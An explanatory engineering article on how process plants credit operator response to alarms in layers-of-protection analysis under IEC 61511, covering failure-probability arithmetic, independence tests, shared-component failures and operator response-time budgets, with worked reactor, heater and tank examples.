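# Crediting operator response to alarms as a protection layer, and what it implies for remotely supervised robots

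## How a process plant counts its protection layers

Chemical plants, refineries and similar sites count operator response to alarms as a safeguard when they estimate how often a serious accident will happen. An instrument detects a value out of range, an alarm sounds in the control room, and an operator closes a valve or stops a pump before the problem causes a fire or toxic release. Safety engineers usually assume a one-in-ten chance that this safeguard fails, and multiply that by the figures for the surrounding equipment. Rules about when operator response can be counted at all have developed since the 1990s. Companies that supervise robots remotely now face much the same problem of deciding how much safety the supervisor adds, and under what conditions.

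The main rules are in IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers safety instrumented systems, the separate sets of sensors, logic and valves or switches that bring a process plant to a safe state. Part 1 contains the requirements and Part 2 the guidelines for applying them. India adopted both unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009 for Part 1, 2008 for Part 2). Part 3, the IEC's *Functional safety* (2003), gives methods for determining how reliable a safety function must be. The IEC replaced this first edition with a second in 2016. Part 1 also has a 2016 edition, which Mary Ann Lundteigen treats as one of the two most important standards in her teaching text, *Functional Safety* (2026).

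Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each independent layer and compares the result with a target. In the late 1980s the American chemical manufacturers' association listed "sufficient layers of protection" among the parts of a good safety programme, but plants had no agreed way to tell how many were sufficient. According to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) that gave the method its usual form, people sometimes settled the matter by emotional appeal, or in favour of whoever argued loudest or longest. CCPS, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up in 1985, sketched a numerical method in 1993. Several companies then developed the idea on their own, and attendees at a conference in Atlanta in October 1997 agreed that it needed a book.

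### One deviation and the barriers in its way

Annex F of the 2003 Part 3 contains a worked example about a reactor that makes polymer in batches. Steam in a jacket heats the vessel, and vapour passes through a column of fibre-reinforced plastic to a condenser, where cooling water turns it back into liquid. If the cooling water fails, the vapour stops condensing and the pressure climbs. The plastic column is the weak point, and when it bursts, flammable vapour escapes and a spark can ignite it with people nearby.

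Several barriers protect against overpressure. A loop in the basic control system, the ordinary automation that runs the plant, measures the reactor temperature and shuts off the steam when the temperature passes its set point. A flow meter on the cooling water raises an alarm when the flow drops, and the operator shuts off the steam by hand. A safety instrumented system can shut off the steam automatically, using a pressure signal, a relay and a block valve in the steam line. If the pressure still rises, a relief valve opens below the column's design pressure and lets the gas out.

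The alarm probably sounds first, since the water flow drops before the reactor heats up. The order does not affect the LOPA result, because each layer must be able to stop the sequence alone and the layers' failure probabilities are multiplied. Of the barriers around this reactor, only the alarm needs a person to act at the moment of danger. Lundteigen accordingly puts alarm-response procedures under organisational safety, with evacuation plans and emergency preparedness, and reserves the term "functional safety" for the automatic systems.

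### Frequencies, probabilities and grades

An initiating event is the failure or error that starts an accident sequence, such as a loss of cooling water or a steam control loop that fails and keeps heating the reactor. Analysts give each event a frequency per year and work through it separately. The IEC gives rough frequency bands. Single instrument failures, and human errors that could release material, happen more often than once in 100 years. Combinations of instrument failure and operator error happen between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, and a vessel fails spontaneously less than once in 10,000 years. Unless engineers build the control system to IEC 61511, they have to assume that it fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years.

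The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safeguard fails when needed, so a PFD of 0.1 means one failure in ten demands. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD, or 10 here. A safeguard's credit is the risk reduction that the analysis counts for it.

Each function of a safety instrumented system, such as closing the steam valve at high pressure, also has a grade called a safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 means a PFD from 0.1 down to 0.01. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which ends at 10⁻⁵. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text of Part 1, a control system not built to the standard can be credited with a risk reduction factor of less than 10, which puts it below SIL 1. Operator response to an alarm has a similar limit of 10.

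### The formula

With f₀ for the frequency of the initiating event, the frequency of the accident is

$$f = f_0 \times \mathrm{PFD}_1 \times \mathrm{PFD}_2 \times \dots \times \mathrm{PFD}_n$$

The company compares f with its target T for an event of that severity. If f is below T, the layers suffice. If f is above T, the IEC wants the team to look for an inherently safer design, such as a smaller inventory or a stronger vessel, before adding a safety instrumented function. The PFD of that function may be at most T divided by f. The team repeats this for every initiating event that can lead to the same accident, and adds the results.

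Multiplying by a PFD makes sense when demands are rare. If a safeguard fails one time in ten, a demand every ten years leads to about one accident a century, but a demand every week leads to about five a year. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text of Part 2, the dividing line for safety instrumented functions is about one demand a year. Above one demand a year, engineers grade the function by its rate of dangerous failures per hour instead of its PFD.

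### The reactor in numbers

In the IEC example, the plant has lost cooling water once in fifteen years. The team rounds this up to once in ten years to be on the safe side, then multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failing when needed.

| Item | Grounds in the example | Factor | Running product (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water | Once in 15 years, rounded up | 0.1 a year | 10⁻¹ |
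| Ignition control | Strict procedure for replacing electrical equipment, so a spark is less likely | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| Temperature control loop | Very reliable, but 0.1 is the best value open to it | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| Low-flow alarm and operator | Operator always in the control room; alarm on a different controller from the temperature loop | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Restricted access | Visitors sign in; maintenance only during shutdown | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
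| Relief valve | Right size, yearly test, no plugging in 15 years | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |

The result is one fire with someone nearby in ten million years. Ignition control and restricted access make it less likely that a rupture ignites and that someone is nearby when it does, but they don't help prevent the rupture. Without those two factors, the example gives a rupture frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, which the control loop, the operator and the relief valve have to achieve on their own.

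For the second initiating event, failure of the steam control loop, the team does not count that loop as a layer, since it cannot protect against its own failure. The product rises to 10⁻⁶. The team keeps the factor of 0.1 for the alarm, which is doubtful. The alarm measures cooling-water flow, and a steam valve that sticks open does not change that flow, so the alarm would not sound. The vessel also has a high-pressure alarm that might serve instead, but the example does not examine whether an operator would have time to act on it. A credit applies to one alarm in one sequence, so copying it from one row of the worksheet to the next can easily overstate the protection.

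The company's criteria are already met, but the team adds a safety instrumented function with a PFD of 0.01 because the vessel already has a pressure transmitter and the extra cost is small. This lowers the frequencies of the two sequences to 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. Assuming a 50% chance that the fire kills the person exposed, the risk of a death is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

### The same reactor without the alarm

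If the alarm does not qualify, perhaps because it shares a controller with the temperature loop, its factor of 0.1 becomes 1, and the frequency after loss of cooling water rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ a year. Whether this matters depends on the company's target. The example does not give one, so the targets used here are illustrative. Both figures would meet a target of 10⁻⁵ a year.

| Target (per year) | With the alarm credit | Without it |
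|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Already met | Needs a further PFD of 0.3 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁸ | Needs a further PFD of 0.3 | Needs a PFD of 0.03: SIL 1 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁹ | Needs a PFD of 0.03: SIL 1 | Needs a PFD of 0.003: SIL 2 |

A PFD of 0.3 reduces risk only about threefold, which another ordinary instrument loop can provide if it is independent of the other layers. A reduction of more than tenfold requires a safety instrumented system. The IEC 61511 requirements for such a system include a written specification, separation from the control system, and proof tests for the life of the plant. Since each SIL spans a factor of ten, losing a tenfold credit raises the requirement by one SIL.

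Two calculations in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of Part 2 illustrate how much hardware a grade requires. A single switch, relay logic and a single valve give a PFD of 7.7 × 10⁻³, in the SIL 2 range. A PFD of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, in the SIL 3 range, takes three transmitters of which two must agree, logic with the same voting, and two valves, either of which is enough on its own. A plant that credits its operator with a factor of ten therefore saves considerable money, which is a good reason to examine the credit closely.

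### The tests of an independent layer

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If one broken sensor disables both the control loop and the alarm, their joint PFD can be as high as 0.1, instead of the 0.01 the formula gives. In an example from the Part 2 guidance, two copies of the system with three transmitters each reduce risk by a factor of about 3,300, and multiplying those factors gives a combined reduction of more than ten million. The IEC rejects that figure because a shared specification, the same maintenance crew, a frozen air line or a lightning strike can defeat both copies together.

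An analyst may call a safeguard an independent protection layer only if it can stop the sequence by itself, whatever started it and whether or not the other safeguards work. The 2003 annex lists four qualities that a layer must have, and the relief valve on the reactor has all of them.

- **Specific.** Its designers meant it for one hazardous event. The valve is there for overpressure.
- **Independent.** It shares nothing with the other layers that could disable both. The valve needs no signal from the control system.
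- **Dependable.** Engineers can count on it to work, and the design allows for random breakdowns as well as built-in mistakes. The valve is large enough for the gas that a cooling failure produces, and nobody can close it off from the column during operation.
- **Auditable.** Staff can check regularly that it still works. They remove and test the valve every year.

CCPS has since lengthened the list to seven attributes, which Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, gives as independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Functionality includes acting within the time available. This is much harder to establish for a person, who first has to notice an alarm and work out its cause, than for a relief valve, where it is a matter of sizing.

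The annex also sets a numerical threshold that is hard to reconcile with its own example. To count as independent, a layer had to cut the risk by at least a factor of 100, yet the next criterion is an availability of 0.9 or more, which corresponds to a factor of only 10. Read literally, the hundredfold threshold excludes the alarm with its operator, the control loop and practically every SIL 1 function. The worksheet avoids this conflict by putting the control loop and the alarm in columns headed "protection layers" and only the relief valve in the column for independent ones. But all the columns go into the same product, so the alarm contributes its full factor of ten and the separate heading has no effect on the result.

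The IEC took the annex's method from the 1993 CCPS guidelines, which may be where the stricter figure came from. Practice was less strict. A table from the 2001 LOPA book, posted by the AIChE (the engineers' institute behind CCPS), lists the basic control system as an independent layer with a PFD of 0.1. Part 1 of the standard defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk, with no minimum. The second edition of Part 3, the IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), keeps the LOPA annex, its clause on independent layers and the alarm step in the example, and adds another annex that does the analysis with a risk matrix. Anyone working to the current edition should take the threshold from the clause on independent layers, not from the 2003 wording.

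## What IEC 61511 allows an alarm and its operator to be credited with

A company may claim up to a tenfold risk reduction for an alarm and its operator without building the alarm to IEC 61511. To claim more, it must design the whole chain from sensor to final equipment as a safety instrumented system. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of Part 2 lists the parts of that chain: the sensor that detects the hazardous condition, the presentation of the alarm, the human response, and the equipment the operator uses to end the hazard. On the batch reactor, these would be the cooling-water flow meter, the alarm on the control-room screen, the operator's response, and the steam valve.

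A claimed risk reduction factor of ten or less still needs support. The company must have a written description of the response, the operator must have enough time to carry it out, and there must be assurance that the operator will be trained in it. An alarm that leaves the operator to diagnose the problem and choose a remedy hardly meets the requirement for a written response, because nobody has decided beforehand what the operator should do, such as which valve to close. The IEC also expects the credit to reflect how quickly the operator must act and how complicated the action is. Ten is therefore a maximum, and a hard task with little time may justify only a factor of 2 or 3, or no credit.

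An alarm can be credited with a risk reduction of at most ten, which is where SIL 1 begins. The second edition changed the limit for the basic control system from less than ten to ten or less, so it now matches the alarm's. The IEC also caps the failure rate that a company may claim for its control system, because any better figure would fall in the range reserved for systems that meet the standard. The same reasoning fits the alarm, so a company that wants to claim SIL 1 performance for one has to engineer it to SIL 1 requirements.

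An alarm can also be credited indirectly, for reducing how often the safety instrumented system has to act. If a deviation would call on the system twice a year and the operator deals with nine cases in ten, demands drop to one every five years. The IEC allows this only if the alarm's sensor is not part of the safety instrumented system and does not also serve a control loop whose failure would cause the demand. The analyst has to count the alarm either as a lower demand rate or as a separate layer, because doing both would count the same operator twice.

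### Claiming more than ten

Under a note in Part 1, when a human action is part of a safety instrumented system, the specification must state the action's availability and reliability, and the performance calculation must include them. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), which publishes a widely used guide to alarm systems, also includes the operator in its definition of a safety-related alarm. In that definition, the claimed risk reduction factor is above ten, the design meets SIL 1 or higher, and the average PFD of the whole function, including the operator, is below 0.1.

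Claims of large risk reduction are very demanding when the protection layer includes an operator. The layer fails if any part of it fails, so the PFDs of the parts roughly add up. In the Part 2 example from the previous section, a single switch, relay logic and a single valve have a combined PFD of 0.0077. If the hardware around an operator has a similar PFD, the operator's own PFD can be at most about the layer's target PFD minus 0.0077.

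| Claimed factor | PFD allowed for the whole chain | PFD left for the operator | Failures the operator may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.092 | 1 in 11 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.042 | 1 in 24 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0023 | 1 in 430 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | None, because the hardware alone exceeds it | – |

If the operator fails one time in ten, the whole chain reduces risk by a factor of about 9, so even the ordinary credit of 10 is rounded up slightly. Claiming a factor of 20 cuts the operator's allowed probability of failure by more than half, and the company has to show that the operator meets that limit. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), the IEC now recommends a human reliability analysis, which estimates the chance of error from the features of the task, whenever a company credits an operator action with a factor above 10.

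### How regulators and industry bodies sort alarms

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the rule to divide alarms into two classes in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, its guidance for inspectors of major-hazard sites on land and offshore (last updated in December 2020). A "low integrity safety instrumented alarm function" reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. A "safety instrumented alarm function" reduces it by a factor of more than 10, and HSE treats it as a safety instrumented system.

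In either class the function has to reduce the risk of a major accident. It needs a sensor, an annunciator (the device that sounds or displays the alarm), a response by a person, and an output, such as a valve, that the person operates directly or indirectly. HSE specifies that the response must not be automatic, so a message telling the operator that a trip has already closed the valve would not qualify.

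Both classes are highly managed alarms, a category with extra requirements for documentation, training, testing and control of changes. Most plant alarms are general alarms, which warn about product quality or equipment that may break down, and don't have to meet these extra requirements.

HSE's guidance gives no figure for the operator's reliability and leaves the company to estimate it. HSE warns that estimation methods, such as the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, need expert users and are open to mistakes. The guidance also does not cover the reliability of tasks in which an operator's failure would start the accident. For large fuel tanks like those at Buncefield, the English depot that exploded in 2005, more specific guidance takes precedence.

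The main alarm standard in the United States is ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation (ISA). *How Much Risk Can Safety Alarms Reduce?* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2018) explains that the standard defines a safety alarm as one that is critical to process safety or the protection of human life, and places it in a highly managed class. Because this definition has no numerical threshold, an alarm with a credit of exactly ten can be a safety alarm under ISA-18.2 without being a safety-related alarm under EEMUA's definition. A contractor who promises to treat "all safety alarms" in a certain way should say which definition applies.

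The international counterpart is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). It covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, including those from a safety instrumented system. For highly managed alarms, it has separate clauses on testing, refresher training, taking an alarm out of service and "shelving" (hiding an alarm temporarily). It also has a clause on an independent display for safety-related alarms. A company can therefore follow IEC 62682 for all its credited alarms and add the design requirements of IEC 61511 for any that it credits with a risk reduction factor of more than ten.

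Until recently, no consensus standard specifically covered protection layers credited with a risk reduction factor of ten or less. As a result, according to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, companies relied on these layers to reduce risk but did not always test or document them, control bypasses or review changes. The ISA published a standard for these low-integrity protection layers in late 2025. Ed Marszal, a member of the ISA committee and head of the safety consultancy Kenexis, said in January 2025, while the committee was still discussing the text, that it would require testing, documentation and a check that the design is adequate, though not necessarily a SIL calculation. American plants still do not have to apply IEC 61511 to layers credited with a factor of ten.

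### From no credit to a hundredfold

Company practice varies much more than the rule suggests. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), presented at an American Institute of Chemical Engineers conference, drew on a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners worldwide. Some companies gave alarms no credit in LOPA, while others allowed a factor of up to 100. The survey predates the second edition of IEC 61511 and the advice on human reliability analysis that came with it, so the highest credits may have fallen since.

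Fialkowski and his co-authors describe how a designer might argue for a factor of more than ten by giving the alarm its own sensors, its own panel and a controller certified for SIL 3. They add that many designers are, with reason, uncomfortable with this, and ask whether anyone could confidently assume that an operator would fail only once in 100 alarms. They do think a factor of 100 is possible for some well-designed alarms, such as a warning light outside a shed that may contain a deadly atmosphere, or an evacuation horn that sounds when gas escapes. People responding to these alarms only have to stay out or leave. They don't have to diagnose a fault or find the right valve, so the examples do little to support a hundredfold credit for a control-room operator.

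In the same article, Fialkowski and colleagues think a factor of 1, which gives no credit, may be right if a site does not monitor how its alarm system performs or if its operators face too many alarms.

Giving operator response no credit is the cautious choice, but it usually means the automatic system needs one SIL more. *At the intersection of alarms and safety systems*, by Swindler, Carlton and Slaugenhaupt, describes how a plant can take the credit and then lose the protection without noticing. One team looks for hazards early in the design, another does the LOPA, and a third, perhaps much later, reviews the alarms. The third team may have about 10,000 alarms to review, of which perhaps 15% relate to safety, and get through a little over a hundred a day. If the earlier documents do not clearly mark the credited alarms, the team can design one wrongly or miss it. The automatic system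 then keeps its lower SIL, although the layer that justified it no longer works.

Kenexis, a consultancy, objects to putting alarms under IEC 61511. The standard covers complete functions, from sensor to final valve, and Kenexis argues that setting SIL targets for incomplete loops produces nonsense such as a "SIL 3 operator". It recommends designing alarms to ISA-18.2.

Under the Part 2 guidance, a SIL belongs to a function as a whole, and a component has none outside its use in a specific function, so nobody has to assign one to the operator. A sensor, an alarm, a person and a valve together make a complete function, and the person contributes a failure probability to it, as the valve does. This answers the logical objection, but it doesn't make a SIL 3 alarm function any more plausible, because the hardware in the table above alone has a failure probability several times the SIL 3 limit.

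Kenexis still has a practical point. Engineers know how to test a valve and add a second one if the first isn't reliable enough, and much of IEC 61511 requires this kind of work. They have no equally firm way to establish that an operator fails once in 24 alarms rather than once in 8. A company that claims a risk reduction factor of 20 must meet the whole standard for the equipment, yet its result still depends mostly on an estimate of the operator's reliability. For most plants it is easier to claim only ten and get the rest of the risk reduction from an automatic function.

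### When the alarm shares a part with the failure

An alarm deserves no credit if the event that starts the accident also disables the alarm. Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which a liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and may burst, which in a refinery can cause a fatal fire or a toxic release. The basic control system regulates the flow, raises an alarm when the tube metal gets too hot, and can turn the burner down to a minimum flame when the flow is low.

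If the flow transmitter sticks at a normal reading while the real flow falls, the control loop does not respond, and a low-flow alarm that uses the same transmitter does not sound. The tube temperature alarm has its own sensor and still works, so it is the one to credit.

A second flow transmitter helps less than it might seem because both instruments measure the same fluid, and the small pipes connecting them to the process can plug at the same time for the same reason. Similarly, the Part 2 guidance says that using different manufacturers gains little if both instruments connect to the process in the same way.

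The equipment the operator uses needs the same check. If the accident begins because the steam control valve on the batch reactor sticks open, the operator can't stop it by ordering that valve to close. The written response has to name another valve, and the operator has to be able to reach it in time.

#### Sharing a controller

The diagram of an independent layer in the 2003 guidance shows separate sensors, input cards, controllers and output cards. In the accompanying example, a pressure loop can count as protection against a failed flow loop only if it has its own transmitter, an independent controller and a separate final element, such as a vent valve to the flare.

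The second edition is more permissive about the control system but stricter about the number of credits. Unless the control system meets IEC 61511, an analyst may credit it with at most one layer if it started the sequence, and at most two if something else did. Each layer must also be separate enough from the initiating event and from the other layer that its claimed risk reduction still holds.

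If the heater's flow control loop fails, the analyst may count the temperature alarm or the minimum flame, but not both. In practice only the alarm is available, because the minimum flame relies on the same flow sensor as the failed loop. If a pump with a simple manual switch fails instead, the control system did not cause the problem, so both layers can count and together may reduce the risk by a factor of 100.

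Marszal defends this compromise with fault trees, diagrams that trace how combinations of component failures lead to an accident. If two layers share only the central processor, he finds, they can still reach a combined factor of 100, but three can't reach 1,000. The reason is visible in a short formula. With c for the chance that the shared part has failed and a for the chance that the separate parts of any one layer fail, the chance that n layers all fail is

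$$\mathrm{PFD}_{\text{joint}} = c + (1 - c)\,a^{n}$$

With illustrative values of c = 0.001 and a = 0.09, one layer has a PFD of 0.091, or a risk reduction factor of 11. Two layers have a joint PFD of 0.0091 and a factor of 110, almost what multiplying the single-layer factors would give. Three layers have a joint PFD of 0.0017 and a factor of about 580, whereas multiplication would give more than 1,300. Adding more layers can never raise the factor above 1,000, because the processor alone has a PFD of 0.001.

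The standard does not treat a "hot backup" controller, which many control systems have to take over when the main one fails, as independent, although vendors often describe it as redundancy. The two controllers share hardware and firmware, and the backup takes over only if the system detects the fault. Marszal's rule of thumb is to use separate measuring devices, input and output cards, and final devices, so that only the processor is shared.

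#### Asking operators to correct their own mistakes

The initiating event can also be a person's error. Suppose the reactor operator closes the wrong valve and cuts off the cooling water. The low-flow alarm's sensor and controller have nothing to do with the mistake, but the alarm goes to the person who made it. If the operator pressed the wrong button by accident, the alarm may well reveal the slip within seconds. If the operator misunderstood the procedure or the plant's state, the same misunderstanding can make the alarm look false or unimportant. Because of this second possibility, the probabilities of the original error and of a failed response to the alarm can't be multiplied as if they were unrelated. The safe course is to give the alarm no credit unless a different person, who had no part in the original decision, answers it.

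This case probably comes up more often now than under the first edition. The 2003 guidance let analysts leave an operator error off the list of initiating events in many cases where a permit procedure or a lock prevented inadvertent action. The IEC deleted that advice from the second edition, and Primatech considers the old practice hard to justify. As more analyses start with a human error, analysts will more often have to consider who responds to the alarm.

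#### Two alarms for one person

An analyst might also credit two alarms in the same sequence, such as low flow and high temperature, with a risk reduction factor of ten each. If the alarms have separate sensors and cards, they can pass every equipment check. A note in the second edition lists things that layers might share, including processors, input and output modules, field devices, networks, operator displays and bypass tools. As Marszal reads it out, the list does not mention the operator, but the main clause still requires the layers to be independent of each other.

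The formula for a shared processor also applies to a shared operator. Suppose each response fails one time in ten, and half of those failures have causes that would defeat both responses, such as an operator who is away from the desk, overloaded or convinced that the instruments are wrong. The joint PFD is then about 0.053. The second alarm raises the risk reduction factor from 10 to 19, whereas multiplying the two factors would give 100. The one-half share is an assumption, but any reasonable share would leave the combined factor far below 100.

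A second alarm still helps when equipment fails, since the operator may see the temperature alarm when the flow meter has broken. That benefit belongs in the PFD of a single alarm function with two sensors. Two separate credits would need two people who can each stop the accident alone, for example one in the control room and one out on the plant with a separate alarm and valve.

### The editions in force in late 2026

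The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, is still in force. The IEC (2026) sells it with a 2017 amendment to Part 1 and two technical reports. The Part 2 guidance on alarms, which the Indian text gives in its 2003 wording, is now in Annex A. The dividing line at ten remains in the current Part 1, which applies it to the basic control system. HSE also uses it for its alarm classes, which are based on the British version of the second edition.

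The first committee draft of the third edition of IEC 61511 is planned for August 2026, according to Electrosuisse's *Jahresbericht 2025 TK 065* (2026), the annual report of the Swiss committee that follows these standards. More drafts and votes normally follow, so companies can expect to work under the 2016 rules for some time.

IEC 61508, the general standard from which the IEC developed 61511 for the process industries, is much closer to a new edition. National committees accepted the earlier voting drafts, although the United States and the Netherlands voted against Parts 1 and 4, and Denmark also voted against Part 4, which contains the definitions. Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC (2026), but the published edition is still the one from 2010.

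The new edition of IEC 61508 will do little to settle how far a company can rely on a person. The voting draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), allows a person to form part of a safety-related system and requires any safety strategy to consider human influence. But its human-factor requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers to outside guidance for the rest. This matters beyond the process industries because IEC 61508 is meant for sectors that have no functional safety standard of their own. A company can include a remote operator in a safety function under IEC 61508, but the standard gives little detail on how to design for that person.

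The alarm standard IEC 62682 was also revised in 2022, replacing the 2014 edition, but HSE's guidance still cites the British version of the older text. IEC 62682 follows the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*. ANSI's online store marks that edition as historical, so a company that cites ISA-18.2 in a contract should check which edition applies.

IEC 61511 now recommends analysing the operator's reliability to justify a factor above ten, but IEC 62508, the standard on human aspects of dependability, gives less help with the calculation than before. Its second edition puts less emphasis on human error and methods for determining error rates, and gives more space to how organisations can support people in their work (IEC, 2025).

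## How much time the operator must have

IEC 61511 lets a company credit an alarm only if the operator has enough time to respond. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, an American Institute of Chemical Engineers paper, reports that a disproportionate share of process safety incidents involve required actions that went wrong or came too late. To check whether there is enough time, engineers separately estimate how fast the accident develops and how long the operator takes to respond.

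The process safety time is the time from the deviation until it is too late to prevent the accident, if nobody and nothing intervenes. The maximum allowable response time is the part of it within which the operator must have noticed, decided and acted. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote a definition from IEC 61511 that starts the clock at the original failure. For an alarm, however, they start it when the measured value passes the alarm's set point, because the operator knows nothing before then. Their formula divides the distance still to go by the speed:

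$$T_{\text{process}} = \frac{x_{\text{hazard}} - x_{\text{alarm}}}{r}$$

Here x is the measured value, such as a pressure or a level, and r is its rate of change. Since nobody knows exactly when a vessel will burst, Akintoye and Harrow use its design limit as the hazardous value.

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, usually want the maximum allowable response time to be half the process safety time or less. Elsewhere they define it as the whole period up to the point of no return, which can be twice as long. A company that uses their method should decide which definition to apply. Half the process safety time is safer because the operator doesn't use all the time available.

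### The parts of a response

Detection time runs from the moment the value passes the set point until a person notices. With an alarm in a staffed control room, it may be under a minute. If operators would find the problem only on rounds made every four hours, Bridges and colleagues count at least four hours. For a laboratory sample, they add up the time between samples, the trip to the laboratory, the wait, the analysis and the report. An operator who is outside unloading a tanker may not hear the alarm, so The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, based on a book by Peter Clarke, makes the operator's presence a separate condition.

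Decision time covers checking that the alarm is real, finding the cause and choosing the action. Bridges and colleagues set this time in advance because people's estimates vary so much. They allow 5 minutes for a simple process that needs little or no diagnosis and 10 minutes for a complex one. Both figures assume a clear alarm, a staffed control room and a written troubleshooting guide. The 10-minute figure comes from an older nuclear estimate that a control-room worker with that much time has a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis. For the kind of alarm a site would credit, Bridges and colleagues think the decision normally takes less than a minute, so the allowance is generous. They give no credit for operator response when the operator would have to diagnose a novel fault.

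Action time covers every step in the written response, including radio calls, the walk, finding the valve and turning it. At least two senior operators and a senior process engineer should estimate it together. The operator must also have reached safety before the allowable time ends.

The plant then needs time to react. Shutdown valves take very roughly half a second to two seconds per inch of size, according to a table in PTQ's *Revamps 2025* (2025), so a 12-inch valve closes in about 6 to 24 seconds. Large rotating machines can take minutes to run down. A heated vessel may go on warming after the operator shuts off the steam, because the hot metal still holds heat. The credit requires that

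$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{plant}} \;\le\; T_{\text{max}} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,T_{\text{process}}$$

where T_max is the maximum allowable response time.

### A tank filling at 10 mm a minute

Suppose a pump raises the level in a storage tank by 10 mm a minute, and a high-level alarm sits 300 mm below the overflow point. The process safety time is 30 minutes, of which the operator may use 15. The operator notices the alarm within 1 minute, takes 10 to decide, and needs 3 to close a motorised inlet valve from the control room, including the valve's travel. The response takes 14 minutes in total, so it is fast enough.

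If the tank has only a hand valve, and reaching and closing it takes 8 minutes, the total response time is 19 minutes, which is too long. One fix is to lower the alarm by 100 mm, which gives the operator 40 minutes before overflow and allows 20 of them for the response.

| Arrangement | Minutes to overflow | Minutes allowed | Response in minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorised valve, alarm at 300 mm | 30 | 15 | 1 + 10 + 3 = 14 | Passes |
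| Hand valve, alarm at 300 mm | 30 | 15 | 1 + 10 + 8 = 19 | Fails |
| Hand valve, alarm at 400 mm | 40 | 20 | 1 + 10 + 8 = 19 | Passes |
| Hand valve, alarm at 300 mm, filling at half speed | 60 | 30 | 1 + 10 + 8 = 19 | Passes |
| Hand valve, alarm at 300 mm, 5-minute decision | 30 | 15 | 1 + 5 + 8 = 14 | Passes |

The last row is valid only if the process is simple and the guide tells the operator exactly which valve to close. Shortening the estimated decision time just to make the total fit the time available does not make the tank safer.

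A response that fails the test can still prevent an overflow. Here, the level is 110 mm below the top after 19 minutes. But the company has less time in reserve for a jammed valve, a slow walk on ice or a first attempt at the wrong valve. Moving the alarm to 400 mm leaves 21 minutes in reserve, although the response then passes by only one minute, and a 10-minute walk would make it fail again.

When estimates indicate that the operator would not respond in time, Bridges and colleagues suggest validating the response another way, such as with timed drills. The site can instead speed up the response, change the plant to reduce the risk, or install automatic protection.

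### What a lower alarm costs

An alarm closer to the normal filling level sounds more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that operators aim to stop filling 500 mm below overflow, and that their actual stopping levels are normally distributed around that target with a standard deviation of 80 mm. About 0.6% of fills would then pass an alarm set 300 mm below overflow, and about 11% would pass one set at 400 mm. At 200 fills a year, false alarms would rise from about one a year to about 21. An operator who has silenced twenty harmless alarms is likely to react more slowly to a real one, and the one-minute detection time would then no longer hold.

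The company can avoid the extra alarms by also lowering the filling target, but the tank then stores less. In a tank 30 metres across, each 100 mm of height holds about 70 cubic metres. A motorised valve costs money, but it shortens the response by 5 minutes without moving the alarm.

### When the value does not rise steadily

When a pump fills a vertical tank at a constant rate, the level rises in a straight line, but pressure and temperature often don't. Suppose a vessel's pressure is rising by 0.1 bar a minute when it passes an alarm at 1 bar, and the limit is 5 bar. The formula gives 40 minutes to reach the limit. If the rate of rise doubles every 5 minutes, the vessel reaches the limit after about 14 minutes, and the operator's half shrinks from 20 minutes to about 7.

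Akintoye and Harrow, of the engineering company Amec Foster Wheeler, therefore checked the formula against a dynamic simulation, a computer model that follows the plant's flows, pressures and temperatures over time. They modeled a column that separates xylene from other hydrocarbons in a new para-xylene plant, along with the surrounding equipment, pipes and shutdown valves. They simulated one failure at a time and measured how long the value took to go from its alarm point to its limit.

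| Simulated failure | Normal value | Alarm point | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerant valve closes, so the gas compressor's discharge heats up | 62 °C | 80 °C | 120 °C |
| Valve at the top of the column closes, so the pressure rises | 0.6 bar | 0.9 bar | 5.3 bar |
| Feed stops and the bottom outlet valve opens fully, so the liquid runs out | 33% | 20% | 5% |

In all three cases the process safety time was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's 2007 alarm guide recommended as the minimum for a credited alarm. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that none of these alarms was effective as a protection layer, although a team that assumed half an hour was available would have credited all three.

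Moving the alarm worked for the tank, but the column's pressure alarm already sounds after 0.3 bar of a 4.7 bar rise, or about 6% of the way, so even setting it at the normal pressure would gain the operator little time. The temperature and level alarms have more room to move, since they sound after about 31% and 46% of the change. But a lower temperature alarm would also go off during ordinary fluctuations.

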